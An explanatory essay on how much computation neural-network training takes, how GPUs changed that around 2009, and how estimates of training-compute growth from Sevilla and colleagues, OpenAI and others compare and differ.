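# How much computing power neural networks need, and whether they progress faster as hardware improves

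## What does it cost to train a neural network, and what could "faster with hardware" mean?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses very many simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps by working through examples. Researchers built the first such systems in the 1950s, and today's chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers use the same idea.

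Training a neural network takes a great deal of arithmetic, so neural networks have developed alongside computer hardware. From about 2009, researchers moved training from ordinary processors to graphics processors (GPUs), chips with many simple cores that do the same operation on many numbers at once. Around the same time, the computing power, or "compute", used to train leading networks began to grow much faster. People disagreed then about whether such networks could lead to intelligence like the brain's. They still disagree about how closely progress in neural networks depends on progress in hardware, partly because "depends" can mean several things. Distinguishing these meanings requires calculating how much computation training takes.

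### Units, weights and layers

A network consists of units, each of which holds one number, and the units sit in layers. The input layer holds the raw data. For a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels that means 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every one of those numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. The results become the input of the following layer, and so on up to the output layer, which for handwritten digits has ten units, one per digit. The output unit with the highest value marks the network's answer. One trip from input to output is a forward pass. A layer in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before is a dense layer, and the weights are the network's parameters, whose count is the usual measure of its size. (Units also have a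 constant term each, the bias, but there are too few of these to affect the cost much.)

Before training, a neural network's weights are random, so its answers are too. Training improves them using a loss function, a formula that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes the standard method, which is to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the loss, then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The gradient is the set of these rates of change, one for each weight. Backpropagation computes it efficiently, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The idea appeared in control theory in the early 1960s, but according to LeCun and colleagues, people did not generally realise its use for machine learning until much later, and practical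 successes on hard tasks came only in the mid-1980s. By 1998, their network, trained this way, was reading several million bank checks a day.

A network is judged by its error on a test set, which consists of examples not used in training. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network only does forward passes, which is called inference. Each use takes little compute, but the uses add up. OpenAI estimated in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* that most neural-network compute at the time went to inference. Training compute includes only the floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions and multiplications, in the final training run.

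### Six operations per weight per example

In a forward pass through a dense layer each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP per weight.

The backward pass has two jobs in each layer. It must work out how the loss changes with each weight, in order to adjust the weights, and how the loss changes with each of the layer's inputs, in order to continue to the layer before. Either job takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did, so the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per weight. *CWM*, a 2025 paper on a language model for computer code, *CWM* (2025), sets out the same derivation. The total is 6, which gives the rule

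training compute ≈ 6 × weights × examples processed

where an image that goes through the network a hundred times counts as a hundred examples. For language models the "example" is a token, a word or fragment of a word, and the rule became common there after Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used it to compare models of very different sizes.

It is an approximation, and Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch AI have worked out where it is inaccurate. The backward pass can take one to three times as much computation as the forward pass, though in deep networks the ratio is nearly always close to two. The first layer takes less computation than the rest because training doesn't need the gradient with respect to the network's inputs. Updating the weights adds 2 FLOP per weight under the simplest method and about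 18 under Adam, a popular and more elaborate one. But programs usually add up the gradients over a large batch of examples before each update, which makes the added computation negligible.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, also do some computation that grows with the length of the text, not the number of weights. Kaplan and colleagues left it out because it was small for the models they studied. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of analysing scaling, includes it and still multiplies by 6.

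The European Commission (2025) included the rule in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, because some duties under the EU's AI Act depend on training compute. In one worked example, the rule gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Developers may use any estimation method they think is accurate to within 30 percent.

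### A small network, worked through

Take a network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, one middle layer of 1,000 units and 10 outputs. It has 784 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 10 = 794,000 weights. Suppose the training set holds 60,000 images, the size of the standard MNIST collection, and the program goes through it 100 times. That makes 6 million examples, and

6 × 794,000 × 6,000,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP.

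A machine that sustains a billion FLOP per second (10⁹ FLOP/s) needs about 8 hours for this. At 10¹² FLOP/s it takes about 29 seconds.

The rule fits this example poorly because nearly all the weights are in the first layer, where each needs 4 FLOP instead of 6. With large batches, the true total is closer to 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP, a third less than the figure above. If the program instead updates the weights after every image, the extra computation brings the total back to almost exactly that figure. Errors of this size hardly matter for a history in which training compute has grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

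Those running times assume the speed a chip sustains, which is lower than the peak speed manufacturers quote because the chip sometimes waits for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, puts large training runs at about 30 to 50 percent of peak. At that rate, a chip with a peak of 10¹² FLOP/s would need roughly one to one and a half minutes for the digit network.

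Researchers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach. This method is useful when a paper describes the hardware better than the network. OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that took between five and six days to train on two GPUs. Counting operations gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the hardware method, with an assumed one third of peak speed, gave about 5.0 × 10¹⁷. The close agreement is partly luck, since OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three. By either estimate, training AlexNet took about 16,000 times as much compute as training the digit network.

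### Networks that reuse their weights

Using 6 × weights gives badly wrong answers for convolutional networks such as AlexNet. In these networks, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and all the units that detect the same feature in different places share one set of weights. LeCun (1989) noted that this sharing greatly reduces the number of free parameters. It does not reduce the arithmetic in proportion, because the computer must apply the shared weights at every position.

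The first layer of LeNet-5, the network in the check-reading system, has 156 parameters but 122,304 connections, because it applies six small filters at each of 28 × 28 positions, according to a walk-through on the website Towards AI. Multiplying the parameters by 6 would therefore understate the layer's training compute by a factor of 784. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* instead counts connections, at 2 FLOP each for the forward pass, and multiplies by three to include the backward pass. In a dense network, each weight has one connection, so the two rules give the same result.

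Compute per parameter still differs widely between whole networks. For each training example, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) reports 149 FLOP per parameter for a translation network and 1,111 for ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks. Parameter count can also overstate compute. Some recent language models route each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and for these Epoch AI counts only the connections in the active ones. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to compute when comparing networks of different designs, and a history of network size can look quite different from a history of compute.

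### Used, bought, needed

Three quantities often go by the same name in discussions of "AI compute".

The rule above estimates compute used. The digit network uses 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP on both the slow machine and the fast one. Better hardware reduces the training time but doesn't change the compute used, unless someone uses the extra speed to train a larger network or to train for longer.

Compute per dollar, the number of FLOP a dollar buys, depends on the chip market. Compute used equals compute per dollar times dollars spent. A steep rise in compute used may reflect better chips, bigger budgets or both. Epoch AI attributes most of that growth since 2010 to spending.

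The compute needed for a fixed result depends on the method. If a new method brings the digit network to the same test error in 10 passes through the images instead of 100, the compute needed falls tenfold on the same hardware. Kaplan and colleagues define a version of this quantity for language models as the least compute that reaches a given loss. People call a fall in the compute needed an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. It has the same effect on results as extra hardware, so some researchers multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". For example, a network trained today with 10 units of compute, by a method ten times as efficient as the base year's, has an effective compute of 100.

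Hardware progress directly affects only compute per dollar. It affects the other two through people's decisions about how much to spend and what to try.

### Moore's law and the end of free speed

The best-known regularity in hardware is Moore's law. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a doubling of transistor density roughly every two years, and notes that people often simplify it to a doubling of performance. For several decades this simplification caused few problems, because processor makers raised the clock speed, the number of steps per second, with almost every generation, and old programs ran faster on new machines without any changes.

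That stopped in the mid-2000s, when clock speeds of ordinary processors levelled off at around 3 to 4 gigahertz because faster switching produced more heat than a chip could shed. The number of transistors kept rising, but makers now used them to add cores, which don't speed up a program that must finish each step before starting the next.

Neural networks, unlike those programs, can divide much of their work among many cores. In the digit network, the 1,000 sums of the middle layer do not depend on one another, so a thousand cores could compute them at the same time. Processing a batch of images multiplies the number of independent sums. The shift in chip design that hurt much existing software suited this arithmetic very well, once researchers had learned to program the chips for it.

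### Level, feedback and rate

"Neural networks progress faster as hardware improves" can stand for any of three claims.

1. Level: more training compute gives better results, other things being equal.
2. Feedback: cheaper compute leads people to better algorithms.
3. Rate: progress speeds up when compute grows faster.

The level claim compares different networks rather than different years. Researchers can test it by training the same design at several sizes and plotting the error. The formulas they fit to such plots are called scaling laws. The claim could hold even if hardware had not improved since 1990 and only budgets had grown.

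The feedback claim is that faster hardware helps researchers find better methods by letting them run more experiments. A researcher whose digit network takes 8 hours to train can test one idea per night. If training takes 29 seconds, they can test about a thousand, and may find a better method that they would not have found by thinking alone. Figures for training compute provide almost no evidence about this claim because they cover the final run and leave out the trials. The European Commission explicitly lets developers exclude compute used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques only through what people learn from it.

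The rate claim is the strongest and does not follow from the level claim alone. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute brings an equal step of improvement. If compute doubles every two years, each step takes about 6.6 years. If it doubles every six months, each step takes about 1.7 years, so progress is four times as fast. In both cases the pace is constant, and it changes only if the growth rate of compute changes. The steps may also shrink as networks get larger, in which case faster growth in compute might only maintain the old pace.

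The effect of faster hardware also depends on how it changes work on algorithms. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that cheap machines with fast arithmetic had made it possible to rely on brute-force numerical methods more than on algorithmic refinements. This can be read as feedback, since such machines made learning methods practical that few people could have used before. It also describes substitution, because researchers who can get a result by using more compute have less reason to look for a better algorithm. Faster growth in compute could therefore go together with slower progress in algorithms, and the two might partly cancel.

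Testing the rate claim also requires a scale for measuring the speed of progress. A fall in error from 20 to 10 percent and a fall from 2 to 1 percent both halve the error, but the first is ten times as large in percentage points. The same results can therefore show progress speeding up on one scale and slowing down on the other.

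## What changed in the computing that neural networks used around 2009?

In the late 2000s, many researchers who wanted networks with several layers used deep belief networks, which learn from examples without labels. These networks were small, partly because one with tens of millions of parameters could take weeks to train on one ordinary processor (CPU). In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) surveyed recent papers and found networks with between 1.6 million parameters, for images of digits, and 3.8 million, for faces. They wanted to train one with 100 million. They acknowledge that their survey is rough, because they could only include papers that gave enough detail, and those papers may not have used the largest networks possible.

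### How a deep belief network learns

A deep belief network is a stack of simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines. Each has a layer of visible units, which hold the input, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit has a weighted connection to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer are not connected. In the basic version, each unit is either on or off, and its probability of being on depends on the weighted sum of the units in the other layer. Training adjusts the weights to make inputs like those in the data more probable. Once one machine is trained, its hidden units provide the input for the next.

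Calculating the ideal change in each weight would take an extremely long run of random sampling. Contrastive divergence is a shortcut that usually needs only one round. The program sets the visible units to a training example and draws states for the hidden units. From those it draws a reconstruction of the example, and from the reconstruction it draws hidden states again. Each weight then changes by

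Δw = ε × (v h − v′ h′)

where v and h are the states of the two connected units for the real example, v′ and h′ are their states for the reconstruction, and ε is a small step size. Real examples become more probable and the machine's own reconstructions less so. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, points out a weakness, which is that the method never directly corrects the probabilities of inputs that look nothing like the data.

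Each of the three passes through the weights takes 2 FLOP per weight, and each of the two products in the formula takes another 2 when the program sums it over a batch. The total is about 10 FLOP per weight per example, compared with 6 for backpropagation.

This arithmetic was hard to spread over several processors. For some other learning methods, researchers had given each processor its own share of the examples and combined the results at the end. In contrastive divergence, each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so Raina and colleagues looked for work they could divide within a single update.

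### Putting the training on a graphics chip

Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs before 2009. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, ran a two-layer network on a GPU a little over three times as fast as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. They argued that special hardware for machine learning had usually failed because it was expensive, quickly became obsolete and had poor software, whereas every PC now had a GPU. In 2006 Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, expressed a convolutional layer's computation as a multiplication of two matrices (tables of numbers), which existing software could already do quickly.

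These chips were awkward to program, though, because until 2007 programmers had to express a calculation as a series of graphics operations (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let people write GPU programs in a language close to C.

Raina and colleagues used CUDA on an Nvidia GTX 280, a graphics card for desktop computers. It had 240 small cores in 30 groups of eight, and 1 gigabyte of its own memory. The cores were fast, but moving data between the computer's main memory and the card was slow. When the researchers multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the job took about 20 milliseconds, and the arithmetic accounted for only 0.5 percent of that.

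The program kept all the parameters in the graphics card's memory throughout training. At four bytes each, 100 million parameters take up 400 megabytes, which fits. The training examples usually did not all fit, so the program copied them over occasionally, in large batches. Between transfers, the card could compute one update after another without waiting for the rest of the computer.

Within each update, the program divided the work at two levels, blocks and threads. In CUDA, each block runs on one group of cores and contains many threads, which are small streams of instructions. When the program drew the units' random states, for instance, each block handled one example and each thread handled one unit. A ready-made library did the matrix multiplications. Threads with consecutive numbers read consecutive places in memory so that the card could combine their requests into one. Having far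 more threads than cores also helped, because some threads could calculate while others waited for data.

### Faster than what?

Raina and colleagues measured the gain by timing single restricted Boltzmann machines of four sizes on a million examples each, using patches of natural images. The CPU had two cores at 3.16 GHz. The last two columns below give speeds calculated from their times, assuming 10 FLOP per weight per example.

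| Weights | CPU time | GPU time | Speed-up | CPU, billion FLOP/s | GPU, billion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9 | 12 | 153 |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 | 14 | 228 |
| 36.9 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 45.1 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 | 3.6 | 261 |

The abstract gives the speed-up as "up to 70 times". Raina and colleagues attribute the higher speed-ups to large matrices, which keep more of the GPU busy, but that explains only a small part of the jump from 16 times to 68 times. Between those two networks, the number of weights grew 8.8-fold, GPU time about 7.5-fold and CPU time about 31-fold. If the CPU had kept its earlier speed, the larger network would have taken it about 26,000 seconds and the speed-up would have been 19 times.

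It is unclear why the CPU slowed down so much. Memory may have been the cause, since Krizhevsky found that memory speed limited his own machines, which also had dual-core processors. Raina and colleagues took some care with the comparison, trying two highly optimised libraries on the CPU and reporting the faster one. The factor of about 70 fairly describes the benefit to a researcher in 2009 who wanted to train a network of that size, but it is a much worse description of the difference between the chips.

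The gain also depended on the kind of network. In a second design, the researchers covered a large image with overlapping square patches and gave each patch its own hidden units and weights. Two networks of this kind, with 28 and 54 million parameters, ran only 9.4 and 10.1 times as fast on the GPU, because the work consisted of many small matrix operations instead of a few large ones. The network closest to their original goal also had this design, with four hidden layers and 96 million parameters. They estimated the training time for such a network at around one day, down from several weeks. With a tenfold speed-up, the earlier time would have been about ten days, so "several weeks" seems slightly too high.

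They also made sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few building blocks, 5 to 15 times faster. They compared a new algorithm they wrote for the GPU with an older one on the CPU, so the speedup combines the effects of the hardware and the algorithm. All of these results are running times. The paper argues that larger networks might work much better, but doesn't test this.

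Claims of large speed-ups were common in other fields too, and researchers at Intel, the largest maker of CPUs, disputed them. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared the GTX 280, the same model of card, with a four-core Intel Core i7 on fourteen kinds of calculation, using programs tuned for both. On average the GPU was 2.5 times as fast as the CPU. It was more than 10 times as fast at only one task, detecting collisions between objects, and it was slower at two. According to Lee and colleagues, many earlier studies had compared carefully optimised GPU code with unoptimised CPU code.

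None of the fourteen tasks was neural network training, but one was matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in training. On that task, the GPU reached 364 billion FLOP/s and the four-core CPU reached 94 billion, a ratio of 3.9. With only two of those cores, the ratio would be about 8. By that standard, the CPU in the 2009 experiment should have reached about 47 billion FLOP/s, but it never exceeded 14 billion. This suggests that about a factor of 8 in the 70-fold speedup came from the GPU hardware, and the rest came from CPU software that used the CPU inefficiently.

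Intel had an obvious interest in the answer. Tom's Hardware, in *Intel*, quoted Nvidia spokesperson Andy Keane as saying it was unclear which codes Intel had run and how it had compared them. But the paper lists all fourteen tasks and names the software used for several of them. A fairer complaint would have been that Intel compared its latest processor with a two-year-old graphics card. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues left out the time for moving data to and from the card, an omission that favours the GPU. People outside Intel also doubted the large figures. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, discussed the Intel work alongside a Georgia Tech paper called "On the Limits of GPU Acceleration".

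*Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) clearly shows the weakness that Lee and colleagues described. Scherer and Behnke trained convolutional networks on a GTX 285 and reported speed-ups of 95 to 115 times. One of their largest networks needed 34 milliseconds per image on the GPU and 3,752 on the CPU. But their CPU program ran as a single thread on a four-core Core i7. Using all four cores could have reduced the speed-up to about 25 to 30 times, and more careful CPU code could have reduced it further.

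The alternative to a GPU was to connect many CPUs. Krizhevsky did this in the same spring, for a restricted Boltzmann machine with 8,000 visible and 20,000 hidden units, or 160 million weights. He divided the units among the computers, and doubling the number of computers, up to eight, nearly doubled the speed. A batch of 8,000 examples still took several minutes at best, so a million would have taken many hours. At the rate in the table, a single GTX 280 would have needed under two hours. One graphics card therefore seems to have been faster than a small cluster, though the comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different settings.

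Krizhevsky's report also shows that the size of networks was limited by how long researchers were willing to wait for them to train. One of his image classifiers had roughly 200 million parameters, twice what Raina and colleagues were aiming for. It was slow and cumbersome to train, and it did slightly worse than a smaller version, probably, he thought, because it fitted the peculiarities of its training images too closely. He had only 50,000 labelled images to train on, so a faster chip would have shortened the training without improving the result.

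### An old algorithm gets enough time

Deep belief networks were developed partly to get around a problem with backpropagation. In a network with many layers, the gradient tends to shrink at each layer as it passes back from the output, so the early layers hardly learn. Researchers therefore either trained the layers one at a time without labels and used backpropagation only for the final adjustments, or used convolutional networks, which have few free parameters. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether plain deep networks did not work or had simply not been trained for long enough.

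They trained five networks of dense layers on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits from the worked example in the previous section. They used the simplest form of backpropagation, updating the weights after every image. Before each pass through the data, the program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all 60,000 training images, so the networks almost never trained on the same image twice. All the training ran on one GTX 280. The smallest network had 1.34 million weights, took 23 hours to train and misclassified 0.49 percent of the test images. The error was 0.46 percent with 3.26 million weights and 0.41 percent with 6.69 million. The largest network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. It trained for 114.5 hours and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.35 percent, the lowest error anyone had published on MNIST.

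A fifth network, with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units each and 8.86 million weights, reached only 0.44 percent, so adding layers or weights did not always help.

Cireşan and colleagues reported that the GPU made training 40 times faster. At that rate, the best network would have needed about 190 days on their CPU. The dispute over baselines applies here too. They noted that special CPU instructions could make the CPU program up to four times faster, and they dismissed using several cores as "not easy". A better CPU program might have cut the 190 days to about a month.

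A better CPU program could not have closed the gap completely, because the speed of memory would have limited it. When the weights are updated after every image, the chip has to read all of them again for each one. The 12 million weights take up about 48 megabytes, too much for the small, fast memory inside a processor of that time. In the forward pass, the GPU program read data at 115 gigabytes per second on average, while the Core i7 in Intel's comparison could read at most 32 gigabytes per second. The GPU would therefore have been at least 3.6 times as fast in the forward pass, however good the CPU program was.

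Backpropagation had been in practical use since the 1980s. Cireşan and colleagues used it to make more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, which took at least 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, over 270 times the compute of the worked example. This much training let the old algorithm match methods that others had spent years refining. They concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but added that the future would belong to methods that combined the two.

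The first half of that conclusion goes further than the evidence. The previous best networks had made 39 and 40 errors on the same 10,000 images. A difference of four or five could easily be luck, so the safe reading is that plain backpropagation caught up with the more complex methods. The warped images mattered as well, and they are a technique, not hardware. Simard and colleagues had introduced the elastic warping in 2003, and without some such supply of new examples, a network with 12 million weights would probably have memorised the 60,000 originals. (Faster hardware made the warping cheaper too, cutting it from 93 seconds per pass to 9.)

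The experiment gives good support to the level claim, that more compute gives better results, at least on this task. Across the four networks that grew in both depth and width, errors fell from 49 to 35 as training time increased fivefold. The experiment also gives modest support to the feedback claim. Although the researchers did not invent a better algorithm, they learned that an existing one was better than people had thought, and they could hardly have learned this without fast hardware.

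The same group, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, then combined several plain networks and brought the MNIST error down to 0.31 percent in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011). Later that year, in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, they put convolutional networks on GPUs and reported the best published results on three benchmarks. On one of these, a set of object images called NORB, their error was 2.53 percent. Scherer and Behnke had reached 8.6 percent on a version of NORB in 2009, also with a convolutional network on a GPU. Their network went through the training images 360 times, whereas the 2011 network needed only five passes. Since both groups used GPUs, a large part of the improvement probably came from the network's design and training.

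### From one graphics card to many

Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. Krizhevsky trained it on two GPUs, whereas three years earlier he had used a cluster of CPUs. By OpenAI's count, training AlexNet took up to 60 times as much compute as training the best network in the 2010 digit experiment.

Le and colleagues at Google instead used CPUs. In 2012 they trained a network with over a billion parameters on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines for a few days, according to *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013). The network learned from unlabelled images, and some of its units came to respond to particular kinds of object, such as human faces. Few other researchers could get access to 1,000 machines.

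Coates and colleagues repeated the experiment in a couple of days with three machines, each holding four GTX 680 graphics cards. Their main problem was communication between machines. A GPU could calculate the gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds per image, but sending that many numbers to another machine over an ordinary office network took at least 8 seconds. So they bought much faster network equipment and gave each GPU its own region of the image, so that the GPUs mostly exchanged data about the borders between regions.

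Much of the saving in going from 1,000 machines to three seems to have come from software and the connections between machines, rather than from the chips. If each of the Google system's 16,000 cores had the same peak speed as a core of Intel's Core i7, the system could in theory do about 400 × 10¹² FLOP/s, more than 30 times the 12 × 10¹² or so that the newer system's twelve GPUs could do. The Google system must have lost most of that advantage to waiting, communication and inefficient code.

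The new network had 1.8 billion parameters and learned from 10 million stills from YouTube videos. Its best unit for faces distinguished them from other images with 88.2 percent accuracy, compared with 64.7 percent for guessing. Coates and colleagues then used all 16 of their machines to train a network with 11.2 billion parameters on the same images, which took about three days. Its best face unit was less accurate, at 86.5 percent. Accuracy also fell from 73.0 to 69.4 percent for cats and from 80.2 to 74.5 percent for upper bodies.

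The result surprised Coates and colleagues. It is a useful counterexample to the idea that size alone brings better results, but a weak one, because the larger network kept nearly the same design and its upper layers saw each image only twice. They also tried adding nonlinear functions to the network and tuned its settings extensively, but these changes improved the numbers only slightly. They thought networks of this size might need new algorithms, and hoped cheaper access to such machines would help other researchers find them.

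## When did the growth of training compute speed up, and how sure is that?

In experiments from 2009 to 2013, a few research groups used far more compute than their predecessors. To find out whether and when the whole field changed pace, Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 machine-learning systems published between 1952 and 2022, about three times as many as earlier datasets contained.

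### 123 milestone models

Sevilla and colleagues call these systems "milestone models". To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and improve on the best results of its time. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or a notable practical use. Any kind of machine learning system could qualify, not only neural networks. The researchers used their own judgement for papers from 2020 onward because these had not had much time to collect citations.

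When a paper did not state its training compute, Sevilla and colleagues estimated it by counting operations or from the hardware and training time. For the hardware method, they often guessed the GPU model from the year of publication if the paper did not name it, and they often assumed that chips reached 10 percent of their peak speed. OpenAI had usually assumed 33 percent, which gives about three times as much compute for the same chips and training time. Such errors shift the whole curve up or down, but they change the estimated growth rate only if they are larger in some years than in others.

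Next they removed models with unusually little compute. They compared the logarithm of each model's compute with the average for models published within a year and a half of it, and dropped any model more than two standard deviations below that average. Many of the dropped models came from new areas of research, such as poker. They kept models with unusually high compute, because they wanted to study the systems that pushed the limits.

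Finally they fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. If a line rises by s orders of magnitude per year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀ 2 / s ≈ 3.6 / s

and a doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year. To see how much a result depended on particular models, they drew 1,000 random samples from the dataset, allowing repeats, and fitted the line again to each sample. They also multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, since two methods of estimating the same model's compute could differ by about that much. The middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval. This procedure is called a bootstrap.

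### Before and after 2010

Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, or grew about 1.5-fold per year, close to the 1.4-fold that Moore's law would give. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, or grew about 4.3-fold per year. The later rate is for what Sevilla and colleagues call "regular-scale" models, which exclude the very largest systems from late 2015 onward. Over ten years, the earlier rate would multiply compute by about 50 and the later rate by about 2 million.

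The early doubling time is based on only 19 models over 58 years, and its 95 percent interval is 17.0 to 29.3 months. The interval for the later period is well below that, at 4.3 to 9.0 months.

Errors in the early estimates could make the true uncertainty larger. For systems from before 2012, OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude, so assuming an error of only a factor of two is probably too optimistic. But the fitted line rises by almost ten orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2010, so even if one end were wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time would still be between about 19 and 24 months.

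The paper reports some of its results inconsistently. It gives the early doubling time as roughly 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the main table and 18 in the conclusion. The 18 may come from rounding, because a slope rounded to 0.2 orders of magnitude per year corresponds to 18 months. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months instead of every 21.3 gives twice as much growth. The main table also has the regular-scale trend ending at 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2022. That cannot be right, because twelve years of doubling every 5.7 months would bring it to about 3 × 10²². A more detailed table has 2 × 10²², along with a narrower interval for the doubling time of 5.1 to 6.2 months. These inconsistencies don't affect the conclusion that growth became much faster.

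Systems that used more compute than any before them show a similar change. Their training compute doubled every 19.9 months up to 2009, based on ten systems, and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, based on seven. The intervals are wide, at 14.4 to 30.4 months and 3.1 to 11.9 months, but again they don't overlap. Sevilla and colleagues warn against relying on record-setting systems, because a few unusually expensive projects can determine the result.

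### Why 2010 and not 2012?

Histories of deep learning, the use of networks with many layers, often start with AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, mainly because of how methods developed. AlexNet was large, ran on GPUs and beat older techniques by a wide margin, but earlier networks shared some or all of these traits. Raina and colleagues' network of 2009 was at least as large, and Cireşan and colleagues' deepest network of 2010 had more layers. That year, a language model by Mikolov and colleagues also beat all its competitors on a test that used text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

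Speech recognition also changed early. In 2009 Deng, Yu and Hinton held a workshop to argue that the field needed deep networks, and by early 2012 four leading speech laboratories agreed that these networks would bring major advances.

The claim that training large models on GPUs was "already common" by 2010 seems too strong. OpenAI described using GPUs for machine learning as uncommon before 2012, which better fits the small number of groups in the previous section. Still, a few groups can change the trend in a dataset of milestone models that includes only seven from 2010 and 2011.

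The growth rates can't show exactly when growth sped up, because they change little with the choice of date. Starting the later period in 2012 instead of 2010 shortens the early doubling time from 21.3 months to 19.6 and barely changes the later one.

The heights of the lines are more informative. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in the data at the transition, and if growth changed pace without a jump, the two lines should meet where the change happened. With a split at 2010, the early line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the regular-scale line starts at about 4 × 10¹⁴, only twice as high. With a split at 2012, the early line ends at about 3 × 10¹⁵ and the regular-scale line starts at about 4 × 10¹⁶, more than ten times as high. When extended, the lines from the 2010 split meet in mid-2009, or in mid-2008 if the later line includes the largest models.

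This supports a date around 2009 or 2010, but individual models lie so far from the trend lines that the turning point could easily be a year or two earlier or later. For example, the five models from 2010 in Epoch AI's current table range from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a factor of about 150.

### Three months, six months or two years

The best-known estimate before 2022 was of much faster growth. OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. They put the doubling time at 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth per year. AI Impacts preserves the original wording, which gives 3.5 months and adds that an 18-month doubling time would have produced only 12-fold growth over the same period.

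Girish Sastry and colleagues extended the analysis back to 1959 in an addendum published in 2019. They found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012, and the trend showed little sign of the booms and busts in AI funding. This agrees well with the early trend in the larger dataset.

Alex Lyzhov argued in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the fast trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. He estimated that the largest training run of 2020, for the language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have used about 550 times as much.

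| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | 10 added | 1959–2012 | about 2 years | 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 | 1952–2009 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| OpenAI, original analysis | 15 | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Lyzhov | largest runs | 2018–2020 | over 2 years | under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale | 72 | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |

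Most of the disagreement comes from which models and years each analysis includes. OpenAI picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and Lyzhov looked only at the largest runs. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they found that compute doubled every 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's figure. They got a doubling time of 4.5 months for the years after that and 5.7 months for the two periods together.

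Growth looks slower over the whole period than in either half because the early trend line, pulled up by a few huge projects, ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the later one starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹. A single line fitted to all the points has to span that drop, so it rises more slowly. Doubling times estimated over only five or six years are therefore fragile.

Both the 300,000-fold figure and Lyzhov's comparison also depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's figure implies that it took about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's table now lists 6.5 × 10²⁰, roughly 200 times less, without an explanation. The difference may come from how much of the computation for simulated games is counted as training.

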